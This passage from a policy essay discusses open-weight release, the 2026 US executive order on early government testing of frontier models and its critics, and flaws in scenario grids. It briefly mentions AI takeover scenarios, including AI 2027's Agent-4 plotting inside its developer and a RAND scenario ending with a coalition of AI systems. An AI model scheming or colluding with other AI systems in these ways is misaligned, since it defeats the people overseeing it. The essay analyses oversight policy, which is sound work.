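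Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download it, which makes it harder for one group to have the only powerful model. But it doesn't distribute the chips needed to run it, so a company with a thousand times as much computing power as its rivals could still run about a thousand times as many copies. This limits how much open release can prevent concentration of power.

Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers then lose control of the model, although export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. American law may also make publication difficult to prevent. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

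Because a developer can still publish later what it withholds now, but cannot take back what it has published, it has a good reason to wait when the danger of misuse is uncertain. That reason is weaker if waiting would let one group gain a lasting hold on power, which might also be impossible to undo.

A government could compromise by helping to protect three or four competing projects. This would keep the models away from terrorists without leaving one project in charge. But the projects would still be racing, so this compromise would do little to reduce the pressure to hand decisions over to AI.

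### The American arrangements of 2026

The United States tried a form of government access in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models this applies to. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to one of the reactions collected in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

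The order called the arrangement voluntary and stated that it did not authorise licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider launch about twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it.

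Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the progressive think tank, published another in Lawfare on October 13. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the secret framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

*Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the order a good start but argues for stronger policy. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order provides the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The main argument for early access is that officials may find dangerous abilities before attackers can use them. The Congressional Research Service agrees this could happen, but warns that companies may decline to take part and that the review may be too short. It adds that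 collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could create a target for hackers.

Critics on the left and right argued that the scheme was voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary system of preapproval. According to an article on Just Security, the courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. But the administration got much the same result by using export controls on one company and making a request to another. The government gained a good deal of effective control over when OpenAI releases its models, even though the decision formally remained OpenAI's.

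Conner worries most about favouritism. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to the best models before an election, or hold back a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that a government that controls AI companies' access to revenue can demand concessions, which could come to restrict free speech.

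The scheme may also favour large companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can protect established firms from newcomers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the secret framework, while open-source developers had largely been unable to preview it. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a different concern, that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors.

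Supporters and critics can both be right, because they are mostly discussing different cells. Supporters want to stop hackers and other attackers from misusing AI in a world of many human-led powers. Critics such as Conner and the James Madison Institute fear a government with too much power. Delaying a product by twelve days is far from an extreme concentration of power, but the ability to decide who gets the best AI will matter more as AI becomes more capable.

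Early government access also has opposite effects within the cell of one human-led power. If government testers also had the best model, a company executive who wanted to seize power would lose some of their advantage, while a president who wanted to do the same would gain. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, 30 days of early access would amount to a 30-day lag if officials used the AI for more than testing and nobody else had anything as good. In 2026 several companies had models of similar strength, so early access gave a much smaller advantage.

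The order does little about takeover by an AI system. Its test measures hacking ability, and the review comes shortly before a company shares its model. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plots inside the company that built it. To catch a system like that, officials would have to inspect models during training and internal use.

Many critics accept that a government may need to intervene. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary, but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner thinks the action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider letting presidents restrict a model temporarily. With such a power, the government would have to disclose what it had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision.

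These safeguards seem better than either secrecy or having no power to intervene, because they would make favouritism riskier for officials and still allow a quick response to a dangerous model. Some secrecy may be necessary, since a published test could show attackers what to look for. But the government could keep the test classified and still publish the rules on who gets early access and how a company can appeal.

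### Neat grids and misleading labels

RAND's grid has one scenario in each of its eight boxes, and some of the scenarios fit badly. "The AGI Coup" is in the row where one actor leads, although it begins with a race between companies and ends with a coalition of AI systems. "The Corked Bottle" is in the column where development halts, but in the story the United States and China keep funding powerful AI after they sign a treaty.

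Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else. They didn't give it a separate column because they thought it would usually favour one side. For people in Brazil or Nigeria, it might be the most important outcome. Pavel and colleagues say their scenarios are neither predictions nor a complete list, but readers could easily assume that a full grid covers every outcome.

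Using more variables makes the scenarios richer, but someone still has to choose among them. The Centre for Future Generations began its scenario project with 25 parameters, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each had only two values. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios. That approach avoids writing a scenario just to fill an empty cell, but a grid at least lets readers see which combinations its designers left out.

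The mix of scenarios can also bias a plan towards one danger. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Similarly, if most scenarios in a collection were AI takeovers, the ability to shut down computers would look valuable in nearly all of them, and independent courts would look useless. Counting every scenario equally doesn't solve this, because a danger with ten scenarios then counts ten times as much as a danger with one.

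Beliefs about what kind of danger AGI poses may also affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Some of those processes also make it harder for a small group to seize power, so officials who think only about losing a race could weaken the country's protection against a coup.

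The exercises do not show that the belief caused the recommendation, since people who favour aggressive action may also be more likely to believe there is a race. Planners could test this by giving two groups the same scenario under different titles, such as "The New '90s" and "One government controls all advanced AI", and comparing their recommendations.
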